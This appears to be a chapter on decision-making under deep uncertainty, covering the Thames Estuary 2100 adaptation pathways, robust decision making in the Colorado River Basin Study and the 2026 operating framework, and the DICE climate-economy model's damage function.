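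The agency has set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. It closed the Barrier 50 times between mid-2013 and mid-2014, but Carbon Brief reported the agency's view that a single year with 50 closures does not make the chance of failure unacceptable. Of the 43 closures made by 18 February 2014, Carbon Brief counted 38 for river flooding and five for tidal flooding. When heavy rain swells the Thames, the agency can close the Barrier against the incoming tide to leave room for the river water, which protects homes in west London. It plans to phase out this use by 2035 to save the Barrier for storm tides.

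### The H++ scenario

The agency based its original plan on government guidance that implied a sea-level rise of roughly 0.9 metres by 2100. The agency's Tim Reeder told a conference that the Barrier would need only small adaptations to last the century under the official projections, according to edie's *‘More defences needed’ against Thames flooding*. He added that London would need more defences under some other climate scenarios.

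The most extreme scenario was H++. In its first version, higher mean sea level and larger storm surges together raised the estuary's highest water levels by 4.2 metres by 2100. The agency later cut this to 2.7 metres, partly because new research gave less reason to expect larger surges in the North Sea. The 2009 national climate projections also included an H++ range for mean sea level alone, with a rise of 0.93 to 1.9 metres around the United Kingdom by 2100. The agency's guidance has kept 1.9 metres for testing plans, which is close to the rise of almost 2 metres that the IPCC says it cannot rule out.

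Scientists set the upper end of the 2009 range by looking at what seemed physically possible, including how fast the sea rose during the last warm period between ice ages, rather than by relying on climate models. They thought a rise near the top of the range was very unlikely this century but could not give it a probability. The IPCC had abandoned the wording "very unlikely" for Antarctic ice two years earlier, and the same criticism applies to its use here.

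The agency's plan depends little on exactly how unlikely H++ is. The agency used the scenario to check whether any sequence of works could still protect London if the sea rose that far. A new barrier could cope with even the worst expected effects of climate change, according to Carbon Brief, but it would cost billions of pounds and take decades to build. A town following maximin would have started building it. The agency instead identified the works that H++ would require and kept the option to build them, without paying for them in advance.

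### Working backwards from the water level

The agency used adaptation pathways, which are planned sequences of actions with points at which the plan can switch to another sequence. A conventional flood planner instead forecasts the sea level and builds a wall to match.

Planners using this method first find the point at which each existing defence stops being good enough. *An adaptation pathway in action*, a fact sheet on the plan, lists these limits for the Thames. The downstream walls reach their limit when the 1-in-1,000-year water level at Southend-on-Sea, near the river's mouth, exceeds 5.24 metres above the national zero for heights. The Barrier reaches its limit when the equivalent level at Woolwich exceeds 6.5 metres. For the upstream walls, the limit is an average of 50 Barrier closures a year.

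None of these limits includes a forecast of sea-level rise. Two of them include the probability of a storm tide, because engineers can estimate it from long tide records. On the scale of Walker and colleagues, the agency treats storms as statistical uncertainty and long-term sea-level rise as scenario uncertainty.

The planners then list what would work beyond each limit. For the Barrier, the agency has seven options. It could upgrade the gates now, or upgrade them later and meanwhile let storm water spill onto four areas of marsh. It could build a new barrier further downstream, at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach. The other three options are barriers with two sets of gates and locks for ships, at Long Reach, Gravesend Reach or the present site. These could close on many ordinary high tides, with one set of gates in use while engineers maintain the other.

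Next, the planners estimate when the water will reach the limit and subtract the lead time (the time needed to decide, get approval and build). The result is the latest safe date for a decision. The agency expects storm tides to become too high for the existing Barrier around 2070. It allows about 30 years for the work, so it must decide by 2040.

After that, the planners monitor the estuary. A trigger is an observed value or event that calls for a decision or action under a plan agreed beforehand. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency brings the dates forward, and if it rises more slowly, the agency can delay them. The agency would switch to another pathway if the change were large enough. The planned heights of the walls stay the same. The agency needs to know only how soon the sea will reach the next limit, not how high it will be in 2100, and it can revise that estimate every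 few years.

### A barrier with a 30-year lead time

A hypothetical barrier will fail once the sea rises 60 centimetres above its 2030 level, and replacing it takes 30 years. The table shows what happens at two steady rates of sea-level rise.

| | 6 mm a year | 15 mm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Year the barrier fails | 2130 | 2070 |
| Latest year to decide | 2100 | 2040 |
| Sea-level rise by the decision year | 42 cm | 15 cm |

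The faster rise brings the decision forward by 60 years. It also changes the sea level at which the planners must act, because the sea rises further while they build. If they chose 42 centimetres as their trigger and the sea rose at the faster rate, it would reach that level in 2058 and they would finish the new barrier in 2088, 18 years too late. If they chose 15 centimetres and the sea rose at the slower rate, they would start in 2055, 45 years before they had to. A good trigger therefore depends on how fast the sea is rising as well as how high it is.

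Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues gave the method a general form in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), which they illustrated with the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. One of them was Warren Walker, who had also worked on the scale of uncertainty. They call the condition under which an action no longer meets its objective an adaptation tipping point, and the year in which it arrives the action's sell-by date. In symbols, the sell-by date of action *a* in scenario *s*, and the latest year to choose its successor *b*, are

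T(a, s) = the first year t in which x(s, t) > x\*(a)

D(b, s) = T(a, s) − L(b)

Here x(s, t) is the water level in year t of scenario s, x\*(a) is the highest level at which action *a* still meets its objective, and L(b) is the lead time of action *b*. In the example, x\*(a) is 60 centimetres and L(b) is 30 years, so T is 2130 and D is 2100 in one scenario, and T is 2070 and D is 2040 in the other.

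Haasnoot and colleagues set out ten steps. Planners describe the system, its objectives and its uncertainties, and look for the problems that arise as each scenario unfolds. They then propose actions, work out each action's sell-by date, and join the actions into pathways. They draw the pathways on a map like a metro plan, with transfer stations where they can switch from one action to another. They choose preferred pathways by comparing costs and side effects as well as sell-by dates. They add contingency actions to keep the plan on course, along with signposts (the quantities to monitor) and triggers (the values of those quantities at which to act). The last three steps are to write the plan, carry it out and monitor it.

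The method can produce a timetable only after people choose a standard of protection. A council that wanted protection against a 1-in-10,000-year tide would get earlier dates from the same water levels. In this respect the Thames plan is a form of satisficing, with the 1-in-1,000 standard as its threshold for what is good enough.

### What the ten-year review changed

The agency reviews conditions in the estuary every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. For the 2021 review, it tracked ten indicators: sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defences, the operation of the Barrier, people and property, erosion, habitat, the estuary's social and commercial value, and attitudes to flood risk.

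At Southend, the sea rose by an average of about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, and by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. The population behind the defences had grown by 14% since 2009. The defences were deteriorating faster than the agency had expected, and the share in the required condition had fallen from 98.6% to 97.5% in five years.

For its new projections, the agency adopted the highest sea-level scenario in the 2018 national climate projections, a rise of 1.15 metres at Southend between 1990 and 2100. It said it would also test the plan against other scenarios. Downstream, the agency found that it had previously overestimated the starting level of extreme storm tides. When combined with the higher sea-level projection and no other changes, this correction suggested that the first deadline there might move later, despite the faster rise.

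It published the new dates in 2023, in the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| Task | Date in the 2012 plan | Date since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream defences, first stage | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose the future of the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise upstream defences, first stage | 2065 | 2050 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

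The upstream date moved by 15 years largely because of a new computer model, which James Brand of the agency and Ivan Haigh of the University of Southampton describe in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*. The model simulates many possible sequences of tides, surges and river flows and counts the closures in each. It includes the natural cycles that make high tides higher in some years than others, and closures rise sharply at the peaks of those cycles. If the agency raises the upstream walls, it can let higher tides into London and close the Barrier less often.

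The deadline for choosing what to do about the Barrier moved for a different reason. The agency still expected to need the new arrangement by 2070, but it now allowed 30 years for planning, approval and construction instead of 20, so it had to decide ten years earlier. Lead times are estimates too, and monitoring the sea would never have shown that this one needed revising.

The Environment Agency's *The Thames Estuary 2100 Environmental Report Summary* (2009) named two front-runners: improving the existing defences and building a new barrier at Long Reach. By 2023, the costs and benefits of the options had moved closer together, so the agency kept all the options open and promised to reassess them by 2030. It does not think current projections justify a barrier with locks yet, but it expects London to need one by 2120 whichever option it chooses first.

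### The plan in 2026

In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that senior agency officials had told ministers the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. According to the Greenwich Wire (2026), which relayed the report, the agency was using the gates more than it had anticipated, and closures were expected to reach 50 a year by 2035. A new barrier could take as long as 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. Rosanes writes in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that heavier use has also made the Barrier deteriorate faster.

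The agency has not adopted these dates. Caroline Douglass, its executive director for flood and coastal risk management, said the agency was "actively assessing options", including an upgrade or a replacement. Its published deadlines remained 2040 for the decision and 2070 for the new arrangement. The same month, the agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), the plan's main web page.

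If the officials are right, subtracting the 30-year lead time from 2050–2060 puts the decision between 2020 and 2030, and a choice made in 2040 could produce a barrier ten to twenty years late. The agency had based the 2070 date on the height of storm tides, whereas the officials were worried about wear. The Barrier may reach its limit on closures long before the sea is too high for its gates.

In an article reposted as e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, Haigh said that the Barrier would last only until 2030 or 2035 if the agency went on closing it for river floods. He was "fairly confident" that it could last until 2050 or 2060, still short of 2070, if the agency stopped those closures, forecast tides more accurately and at some point raised London's walls. The agency is already studying other ways to protect the homes that would be affected by ending the closures, and planned to consult residents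 during 2026, according to the Environment Agency's *West London Communities project*.

### When the warning comes too late

A plan that waits for a signal will fail if the signal arrives after the lead time has begun. In the invented example, suppose the sea rises at 6 millimetres a year until 2060 and at 15 millimetres a year after that. The barrier would fail in 2088, so the planners would have to decide by 2058, two years before the acceleration began. Real planners would also need several more years of measurements to be sure the change was not a natural fluctuation.

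The Barrier's closure record shows how weak a signal can be. According to *Before the flood*, closures rose from four in the 1980s to 35 in the 1990s and 75 in the 2000s, but there were 74 in the 2010s, 50 of them in a single stormy year. In 2021 the agency found no statistically significant increase in annual closures. The sea-level record is clearer. At the recent rate of 3.6 millimetres a year, the sea at Southend would rise by about 30 centimetres between 2018 and 2100. To reach the agency's planning figure of 1.15 metres above the 1990 level, it would have to rise by an average of about 13 millimetres a year over the same period. But nobody can confirm or rule out such an acceleration from a tide gauge today.

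The agency answers that it sets its deadlines from projections, deliberately using a high one, and treats gauge measurements as a check. It moved the upstream deadline to 2050 although barrier closures showed no clear trend. This largely meets the objection for the sea-level rise that the projections include, but answers it less well for a sudden loss of Antarctic ice, which could raise sea levels towards H++ with less than 30 years' warning.

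Shortening the lead time is the better protection against that danger. Suppose the planners in the example completed the designs, approvals and land purchases in advance, and this cut the remaining work from 30 years to 20. They could then decide as late as 2068 and would have eight years to notice the acceleration. Such preparation costs far less than a barrier, and it is useful even if nobody knows how probable the acceleration is.

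### The price of open options

Preparation still costs money, and in the Thames Estuary it also takes up land. The agency says it will need rights to the land for every option until it chooses one. It has marked out areas of interest of 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend Reach, though a barrier would occupy only part of either. The flood storage option would also need four areas of marsh. Demand for land in the estuary is very high, so reserving these sites will prevent homes, warehouses or port facilities from being built on land that the agency may never use.

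A second invented example shows when this is worth paying for. Suppose a town can reserve a site for £200 million. Without the site, the town would be unprepared for a fast rise in the sea, which would then cause £10 billion of extra flood damage. Reserving the site pays if the probability of a fast rise is above 2%. The town could prevent the same damage by building a £20 billion barrier now instead of in 20 years. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, a payment 20 years away counts for about half as much as one today. Building early therefore costs about £10 billion more, and pays only if a fast rise is almost certain.

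People who disagree about the probability, or who refuse to state one, can agree to reserve the site as long as none of them is confident that the probability is below 2%. They would find it harder to agree on the barrier. But keeping more options open costs more. If the town had to reserve four sites at £200 million each, the break-even probability would rise to 8%.

The agency may be close to the point where it should drop some options. It finds the balance of costs and benefits very similar for four of the seven: the two upgrades and the two new barriers with a single set of gates. If the four are equally good, further study will help London little, and choosing one would release land held for the others. Waiting makes more sense if the options would perform differently under different rates of sea-level rise, or if the agency has something specific to find out. It does for the flood storage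 option, which needs more reliable flood forecasts than the agency has now.

The programme was already short of money before the 2026 reports. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* put the cost from 2023 to 2100 at about £16.2 billion, including a replacement for the Barrier, and said the usual government grant would not cover the work. The estimate had risen by around 50% since 2012. The £20 billion reported in 2026 for a new barrier alone is more than the earlier estimate for the whole programme, although the two figures may use different price bases.

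### Flexibility and delay

Politicians like to postpone expensive decisions, and an adaptive plan can help them justify the delay. Hannah Cloke, a hydrologist at the University of Reading, would prefer the agency to choose before 2040. In PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*, she pointed out that the first barrier took 31 years to complete after the 1953 flood, and said, "I think we need to hurry up and make a decision". The agency's timetable allows 30 years, with no extra time for political delays.

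The agency can reply that it published a deadline and, after a review, brought it forward by ten years, which a planner looking for an excuse to wait would not have done. Without the plan there might be no deadline, and London could again put off the work until after a flood.

Even so, reaching a trigger does not guarantee that people will act. The agency maintains 12% of the estuary's fixed defences, or 39% by length, and landowners and other organisations maintain the rest. Many of them will have to raise their walls on time, and ministers will have to find much of the money. The agency now allows 10 to 15 years, instead of five, for planning the first round of downstream works. Since those works are due by 2040, the planning should start between 2025 and 2030. Progress on these walls will test whether flexibility has become an excuse for delay, well before anyone has to choose a new barrier.

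## Colorado River planning across thousands of simulated futures

The Thames planners could build their adaptation pathways around one main quantity, the height of the water. On the Colorado River, in the south-western United States, planners have to allow for snowfall, heat, the growth of cities and the rules for releasing water from dams. For a study published in 2012, they tested the management of the river in 23,508 simulated futures, using robust decision making (RDM), the technique that Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND.

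### Using a model without forecasting

RDM has five steps. Analysts and the people affected first frame the decision by listing the uncertainties outside their control, the actions they could take and the results they care about, and choosing a model that connects them. The analysts then run each plan through the model in many futures, each with a different combination of assumptions. Next they look for the conditions in which each plan fails. They then compare the trade-offs between plans, such as cost against reliability. Finally, they revise the plans and test them again. A revision might add an action that helps in the futures where the plan failed, or a trigger for taking that action later.

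In RDM, analysts use each model run to answer an "if" question, such as whether the reservoirs run low if the river carries a tenth less water and the cities keep growing. The answer is useful even if nobody knows how likely those conditions are. Researchers call this exploratory modelling, and *A new decision sciences for complex systems* (Lempert, 2002) describes it as inductive reasoning over many computational experiments. A forecaster would instead run the same model once or a few times with the most credible assumptions, then design the best plan for the future it produced. Exploratory modelling still requires a model that correctly works out what follows from each set of assumptions. If the model misrepresents how a dam works, the same mistake will recur in thousands of runs.

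Older scenario planning also used multiple futures, but only a few. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical study of RDM, cites a 1996 handbook that recommended two or three to keep the work manageable. A computer can run thousands, but someone then has to make sense of the results.

### Finding the futures in which a plan fails

Scenario discovery is a statistical search for a simple description of the futures in which a plan fails. "Low flow and a long drought" would be such a description. Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, gives the two main measures of how good a description is:

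coverage = failing futures that fit the description ÷ all failing futures

density = failing futures that fit the description ÷ all futures that fit it

Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and the analysts are considering three descriptions of the failures.

| Description | Futures that fit | Of these, failing | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low flow | 400 | 192 | 96% | 48% |
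| Low flow and a long drought | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| Low flow, a long drought and fast-growing demand | 80 | 76 | 38% | 95% |

The first description misses very few of the failing futures, but the plan works in more than half of the futures that fit it. Planners using the second would overlook 50 failing futures and worry unnecessarily about 30 in which the plan works. The plan fails in nearly all the futures that fit the third description, but that description leaves out most of the failures.

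Kwakkel's third measure is interpretability, the number of variables that a description restricts. A description with many conditions may fit the data well but be too complicated to use in a meeting. The EMA Workbench tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* uses a real example with 882 simulated cases, 89 of them of interest. The program starts with all the cases and repeatedly removes a small slice, so that cases of interest make up a larger share of those that remain. Its first result has a density of 100% and a coverage of 51%, but it restricts six variables.

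Kwakkel points out that this common algorithm optimises for density and leaves the analyst to handle coverage and interpretability afterwards. The software shown in Lempert's slides for a talk, published by Cambridge Judge Business School (2020), therefore offers users many descriptions with different mixes of the three. Choosing between them takes judgement, because a planner who fears missing a danger will want high coverage, while one who has to justify an expensive precaution will want high density.

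The usual descriptions also set a separate limit on each variable, which works badly when one variable can offset another. A plan might succeed at very low flow if demand is also low, but fail at moderate flow if demand is high. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* proposes artificial test cases with awkward patterns like this, because earlier comparisons of the algorithms were ad hoc and hard to reproduce.

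A density of 83% means that the plan failed in 83% of the long-drought simulations the analysts chose to run, not that it has an 83% chance of failing in a real long drought.

### The 2012 Basin Study

The 1922 Colorado River Compact divided the river among seven states on the basis of a single estimate of its flow. It gave 7.5 million acre-feet a year to the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the same to the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*, the negotiators relied on an estimated average flow of roughly 18 million acre-feet a year for 1906 to 1921. A 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million acre-feet a year. The bureau, the federal agency that manages the river with the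 states, now says that water use has exceeded inflow in most years since 2000.

The bureau and the seven states began the Basin Study in 2010 and brought in RAND to help. They combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for reservoir operation to make 23,508 futures. Some of the flow sequences came from historical records and reconstructions of the ancient climate, and others from climate models. The bureau's river model simulated each future month by month from 2012 to 2060.

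The analysts focused on two tests. For the Upper Basin, the flow downstream had to average at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year over any ten-year period. For the Lower Basin, the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, had to stay at least 1,000 feet above sea level.

Under the existing rules, the river failed both tests in many futures. Scenario discovery showed that the Lower Basin was vulnerable when the long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. All of the climate projections were at least 2°F warmer than the past, and in those the Lower Basin was vulnerable unless precipitation rose at least 5% above its twentieth-century level. The Upper Basin failed under drier conditions that appeared only in the climate projections.

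The study then tested four portfolios of measures to save water or increase supply. One was designed for reliability and another for the environment. The third combined all the measures from both, and the fourth included only those they shared. Each year, the simulated managers checked the river's flow over the previous five years and the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the large reservoir upstream. If these fell below set triggers, the managers took the next measure on the portfolio's list.

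In the futures with declining supply, the reliability and inclusive portfolios left Lake Mead critically low in the fewest years and cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental portfolio protected the lake less well but cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion. Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012) reported in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges of the Coming 50 Years* that groundwater desalination and conservation in cities and on farms were consistently effective. Seawater desalination was among the options that might help in futures where more investment was needed. In many of the driest futures, even the largest portfolio was not enough.

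The river has since had a very bad drought. By the summer of 2026, the two reservoirs had fallen to their lowest combined level since May 1957, before Lake Powell existed, according to KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026). Without much more rain and snow, Lake Powell was expected to be too low by the following spring to run the turbines in its dam. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) confirms that both reservoirs set record lows that August.

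RAND's researchers had already compared the basin's conditions to one of their failing scenarios, in which the river runs below its historical flow and has a severe drought. They had therefore described the danger well, but this was not a successful forecast, because they never said which future was coming and conditions like these were already in the historical record. A planner with one pessimistic climate projection might have given the same warning.

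The study's effect on the plans is harder to judge. Water managers in the basin went ahead with the measures that looked worthwhile in most futures, and the reservoirs still fell to record lows. They would presumably have fallen further without those measures. But the study had found that such measures would not be enough if the river became very dry, and the states did not agree on larger ones.

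### Does counting futures hide a probability?

Analysts often summarise an RDM study by the share of futures in which each plan succeeds. Let u(a, s) be 1 if plan *a* is satisfactory in future *s* and 0 if it is not. With N futures, the share is

R(a) = (1/N) Σ u(a, s)

This is the formula for expected utility with a probability of 1/N for every future. A planner who picks the plan with the highest share therefore makes the same choice as a Bayesian who thinks all the futures are equally likely and cares only about success or failure. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged this equivalence for their own robustness measure in 1972.

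The assumption matters because analysts have to choose which futures to simulate. Suppose a modest plan succeeds if the river's average flow is at least 13 million acre-feet a year. A costly plan succeeds between 10 and 15 million, above which it wastes too much money. The analysts spread their simulated flows evenly over a range.

| Range of flows simulated (million acre-feet a year) | Modest plan succeeds | Costly plan succeeds |
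|---|---|---|
| 12 to 17 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 to 17 | 57% | 71% |

The costly plan becomes the more "robust" one because the analysts extended the range, even though they learnt nothing new about the river. Likewise, a simple count across all 23,508 futures in the Basin Study would depend on how many flow sequences came from climate models and how many from the past.

*Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* tested whether the choice of simulated futures affects the results of a real planning problem in the Colorado basin, where hundreds of users hold rights to water and those with older rights take theirs first. The study sampled future conditions around recent history, from climate projections, from reconstructions of the ancient climate, and across a range wide enough to include all three. The ranking of users by robustness changed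 with the sample, and so did the factors that seemed to matter most. Planners who had used different samples could have ended up monitoring different factors.

The study also questions the practice of varying each factor independently. Farmers may need more water in the same hot years that reduce the river's flow. If analysts treat demand and flow as unrelated, they will simulate too few futures that combine high demand with low flow.

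The hidden probability is the first of two challenges that Mogensen and Thorstad raise to robust satisficing, the rule of choosing the plan that is good enough across the widest range of possibilities. They say the rule is attractive because a plan that is best under one guess at the probabilities may be disastrous under others that the evidence doesn't exclude. They think the same complaint applies to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which considers only the most pessimistic prior. They compare the set of priors to a committee, and the robust satisficer counts how many members approve of a plan.

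But there may be infinitely many members, so counting them requires a measure of how large each group is. If that measure expresses how probable each prior is to be the right one, then by an old argument of Savage's, the planner can average the priors using those weights to get a single probability for every event. People who reject single probabilities would then have adopted one without noticing. In the sea wall example, putting half the weight on each group of engineers gives a large rise a probability of 0.475.

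Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the argument works only if exactly one of the priors is correct. Some philosophers hold that incomplete evidence calls for an imprecise belief, which the whole set of priors represents. On this view, no single prior is correct, and the size of a group of priors is not the probability that the truth lies in it. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade. Writers on deep uncertainty often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct probability exists but nobody has found it.

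The reply fails altogether when analysts count futures, as they usually do in RDM, because exactly one future will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection "harder to evade" in that case, and the formula for R(a) supports their view.

RDM's supporters can defend it better by avoiding the count. They can report the conditions in which a plan fails and let people argue about whether those conditions are likely. The Basin Study does this by describing low flow and long drought. In later work on the same river, Bloom calculated how probable a severe decline in supply would have to be to change the decision. At about 30%, the study's portfolios would probably no longer be enough, and the basin would need larger changes, such as new pricing or water markets. Someone still has to choose which futures to simulate, but readers can see which assumption the conclusion depends on.

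### Why settle for good enough?

The second challenge is that a planner who wants robustness has no obvious reason to settle for "good enough". An earlier robust rule, from the operations researcher Martin Starr, still has the planner look for the best, by choosing the option that is best under the largest share of possible probability distributions.

The economist Herbert Simon's classic reason for satisficing is that searching takes effort, so people sensibly stop at the first acceptable option. Mogensen and Thorstad accept this as a reason to simulate a manageable sample of futures. But it does not explain the final choice in RDM, where the planner can compare all the plans without further searching. Mogensen and Thorstad also do not want a rule that lets planners take an acceptable plan when a plainly better one is available, so they suggest treating robust satisficing as a minimum requirement.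 The planner can then reject any plan that is worse in every respect than another.

Their own justification comes from voting. Suppose 60% of a committee prefers a carbon tax combined with a subsidy, and 40% prefers a tax alone. If each member votes for one option, the combined policy wins. But if the combined policy is split into two versions, one with a larger subsidy and one with a smaller, and its supporters divide equally, the tax alone wins with 40% of the vote to 30% for each version, although most members still prefer either version to the tax alone. Starr's rule has the same defect, which is serious for planners because they can divide any policy into as many versions as they like. Under approval voting, members vote for every option they find acceptable, so most supporters of one version would also vote for the other.

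This argument works only if the standard for an "acceptable" option stays the same whatever other options are on the list. But RDM analysts usually define acceptability by regret, and adding an unwanted option can change the regret of the others, as the option of moving the waterfront did in the sea wall example. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed threshold. They add that a runaway greenhouse effect nobody could have prevented would still be a catastrophe, even though every option would have zero regret.

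Lempert and colleagues defended regret by arguing that decision-makers don't want their choices to look foolish later. That describes decision-makers fairly, but it is a poor reason to let an irrelevant option change a flood or water plan. The Basin Study's two main tests, the ten-year flow and the level of Lake Mead, avoid this problem because they used fixed thresholds. Mogensen and Thorstad admit that their case is incomplete, because some other voting method, one with no threshold, might be better than approval voting.

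Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that researchers must test whether RDM improves decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that nobody can yet observe the long-run results of long-term plans. The Colorado provides fourteen years of results, but they cover only one river, and there is no way to know what would have happened without the study.

### The rules after 2026

The rules for sharing shortages on the Colorado River date from 2007 and expire at the end of 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation first explored deep-uncertainty methods in the Basin Study and continued to support them afterward, according to *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022). RAND's *Water Planning For the Uncertain Future* is an interactive guide to using these methods in the bureau's planning.

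The University of Colorado Boulder's *Establishing a Framework for Robust Planning in the Colorado River Basin* describes bureau-funded research that builds on a 2018 project. That project connected the bureau's river model to a search program. The program alters the operating rules for Lake Mead, runs the model, and keeps any set of rules that no other set beats on all eight objectives. The objectives concern storage and supply in both basins. People still have to choose among the resulting policies, which have different strengths.

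The states could not agree on a policy and missed a federal deadline in February 2026. At the end of July, the bureau published its final environmental study. Its preferred alternative is a framework that lasts until 2036. Under the framework, Lake Powell can release 5 million to 12 million acre-feet a year, and Lower Basin shortages can reach 3 million. Within these limits, officials will normally write new operating rules every two years.

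This framework can accommodate a very wide range of river flows, partly because it leaves the hardest choices to later rules. The Thames plan also defers decisions, but it specifies the water levels that will bring them forward. An Arizona farmer can learn from the federal limits only that the shortage could be anywhere from zero to 3 million acre-feet.

The Interior Department adopted the framework on 21 August 2026, along with rules for 2027 and 2028 that are meant to keep Lake Powell at or above 3,510 feet. National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026) gives the new limits for the Lower Basin.

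| State | Annual limit, 2027–2028 (million acre-feet) | Cut from normal |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2.04 | 27.1% |
| California | 3.96 | 10% |
| Nevada | 0.25 | 16.7% |

The cuts total 1.25 million acre-feet a year, and the three states must conserve and store at least another 700,000. Bloom's illustrative plan for a dry river called for 2.1 million acre-feet a year of new supply or savings by 2030. The amounts are similar, though they have different baselines. Bloom's plan assumed investment over many years, whereas the states have a few months to prepare for the first cuts.

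### Who gives up the water

The four Upper Basin states face no compulsory cuts, but the framework sets them a voluntary conservation target of up to 200,000 acre-feet. Nevada's governor, Joe Lombardo, called the reductions for his state "unrealistic" in a statement carried by KTNV's *Arizona, California and Nevada would share cuts under federal proposal*. The Upper Basin governors replied that both halves of the basin were suffering from the drought.

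RDM could not have settled this dispute. Its supporters hope that people who disagree about the future can still agree on a plan, and the Basin Study partly supports this, since most of the parties found measures such as urban conservation acceptable. But once those measures are exhausted, every acre-foot one state keeps leaves another with one less, and the disagreement is then about how to value the outcomes.

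The study's tests were not entirely neutral. It used a flow of 7.5 million acre-feet a year to the Lower Basin as a measure of reliability. Arizona regards the delivery of enough water downstream as a legal obligation on the Upper Basin, and KANW reported that the state was widely expected to sue. If Lake Powell released the minimum of 5 million acre-feet a year for five years and 7.5 million for the next five, the ten-year average would be 6.25 million. Modeling can't determine which states must make up the difference, so a court may have to decide.

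Nevada and its water agencies sued first, on 24 August. They argue that the Interior Department misread the law of the river and failed to consider a reasonable range of alternatives. They want the court to strike down the framework and the new rules. The cuts will begin in January 2027 unless a court intervenes or the states reach their own agreement.

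## Economic models of catastrophic climate change

Unlike the Colorado River planners, who ran their model thousands of times without making a forecast, economists who study climate change have more often used a model to find one best policy. To do that, they must choose values for things nobody has measured. Their best-known model is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus first developed around 1990. DICE is an integrated assessment model, which combines the economy and the climate to estimate the costs and benefits of cutting emissions. The United States government has used it in setting an official price on carbon.

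### From emissions to an optimal policy

Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the 2023 version. It works in steps of five years. Population, capital and technology determine how much the world produces, and production causes emissions, minus whatever share people choose to cut. Some of the carbon dioxide stays in the air, and the model converts the concentration into warming, with each doubling eventually adding 3°C. Warming then reduces output:

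Q = (1 − Λ)(1 − Ω)Y

Y is output before any losses, Ω is the share lost to climate damage, Λ is the share spent on cutting emissions, and Q is what remains to consume or invest. In 2020, Λ is about 0.109 × μ^2.6, where μ is the share of emissions cut. Cutting half of all emissions would therefore have cost 1.8% of output, and cutting all of them 10.9%.

A computer searches for the path of investment and emissions cuts that gives the highest total welfare over all generations. The model discounts later consumption at a rate that starts at 4.5% a year and declines. At a steady 4%, a £100 loss 100 years from now would count for about £2 today.

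Under current policies, the model gives 3.6°C of warming by 2100. On the optimal path, the world cuts 39% of its emissions by 2050 and 84% by 2100, and warming reaches 2.6°C. This path is worth $120 trillion more than current policies, in present value. Holding warming below 2°C is worth $107 trillion more than current policies, so choosing it over the optimal path costs about 0.2% of the total value of future consumption. The 2°C limit passes the cost-benefit test if the discount rate is a constant 2%, or if damage is about three times as high as Barrage and Nordhaus assume. All these figures depend on every country taking part at the same carbon price, an assumption they call "highly optimistic".

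### The loss at 6°C

The equation that converts warming into lost output is the damage function. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, the working paper that preceded their article, give it as

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

where T is the warming in degrees Celsius since pre-industrial times. At 6°C, the loss is 0.003467 × 36, or 12.5% of output. For the 2016 version, Nordhaus, in *Revisiting the social cost of carbon*, reported losses of 2.1% at 3°C and 8.5% at 6°C, and both figures fit a coefficient of about 0.00236.

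The estimated loss at 6°C therefore rose by almost half between the two versions, although the new evidence concerned only 3°C. Barrage and Nordhaus took a loss of 1.6% from a survey of published studies, added 1% from a study of tipping points, and added 0.5% as their own judgement of what the studies had left out. Because the estimated loss rises with the square of warming, any change at 3°C becomes four times as large at 6°C.

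Barrage and Nordhaus put a "warning label" on the equation. They fitted it to estimates for 1 to 4°C and say that evidence about higher temperatures is very limited. They defend the narrow range by pointing out that their scenarios stay inside it for the first hundred years. That is true of their central projections, but a planner who worries about catastrophe wants to know what happens if the climate is more sensitive than they assume.

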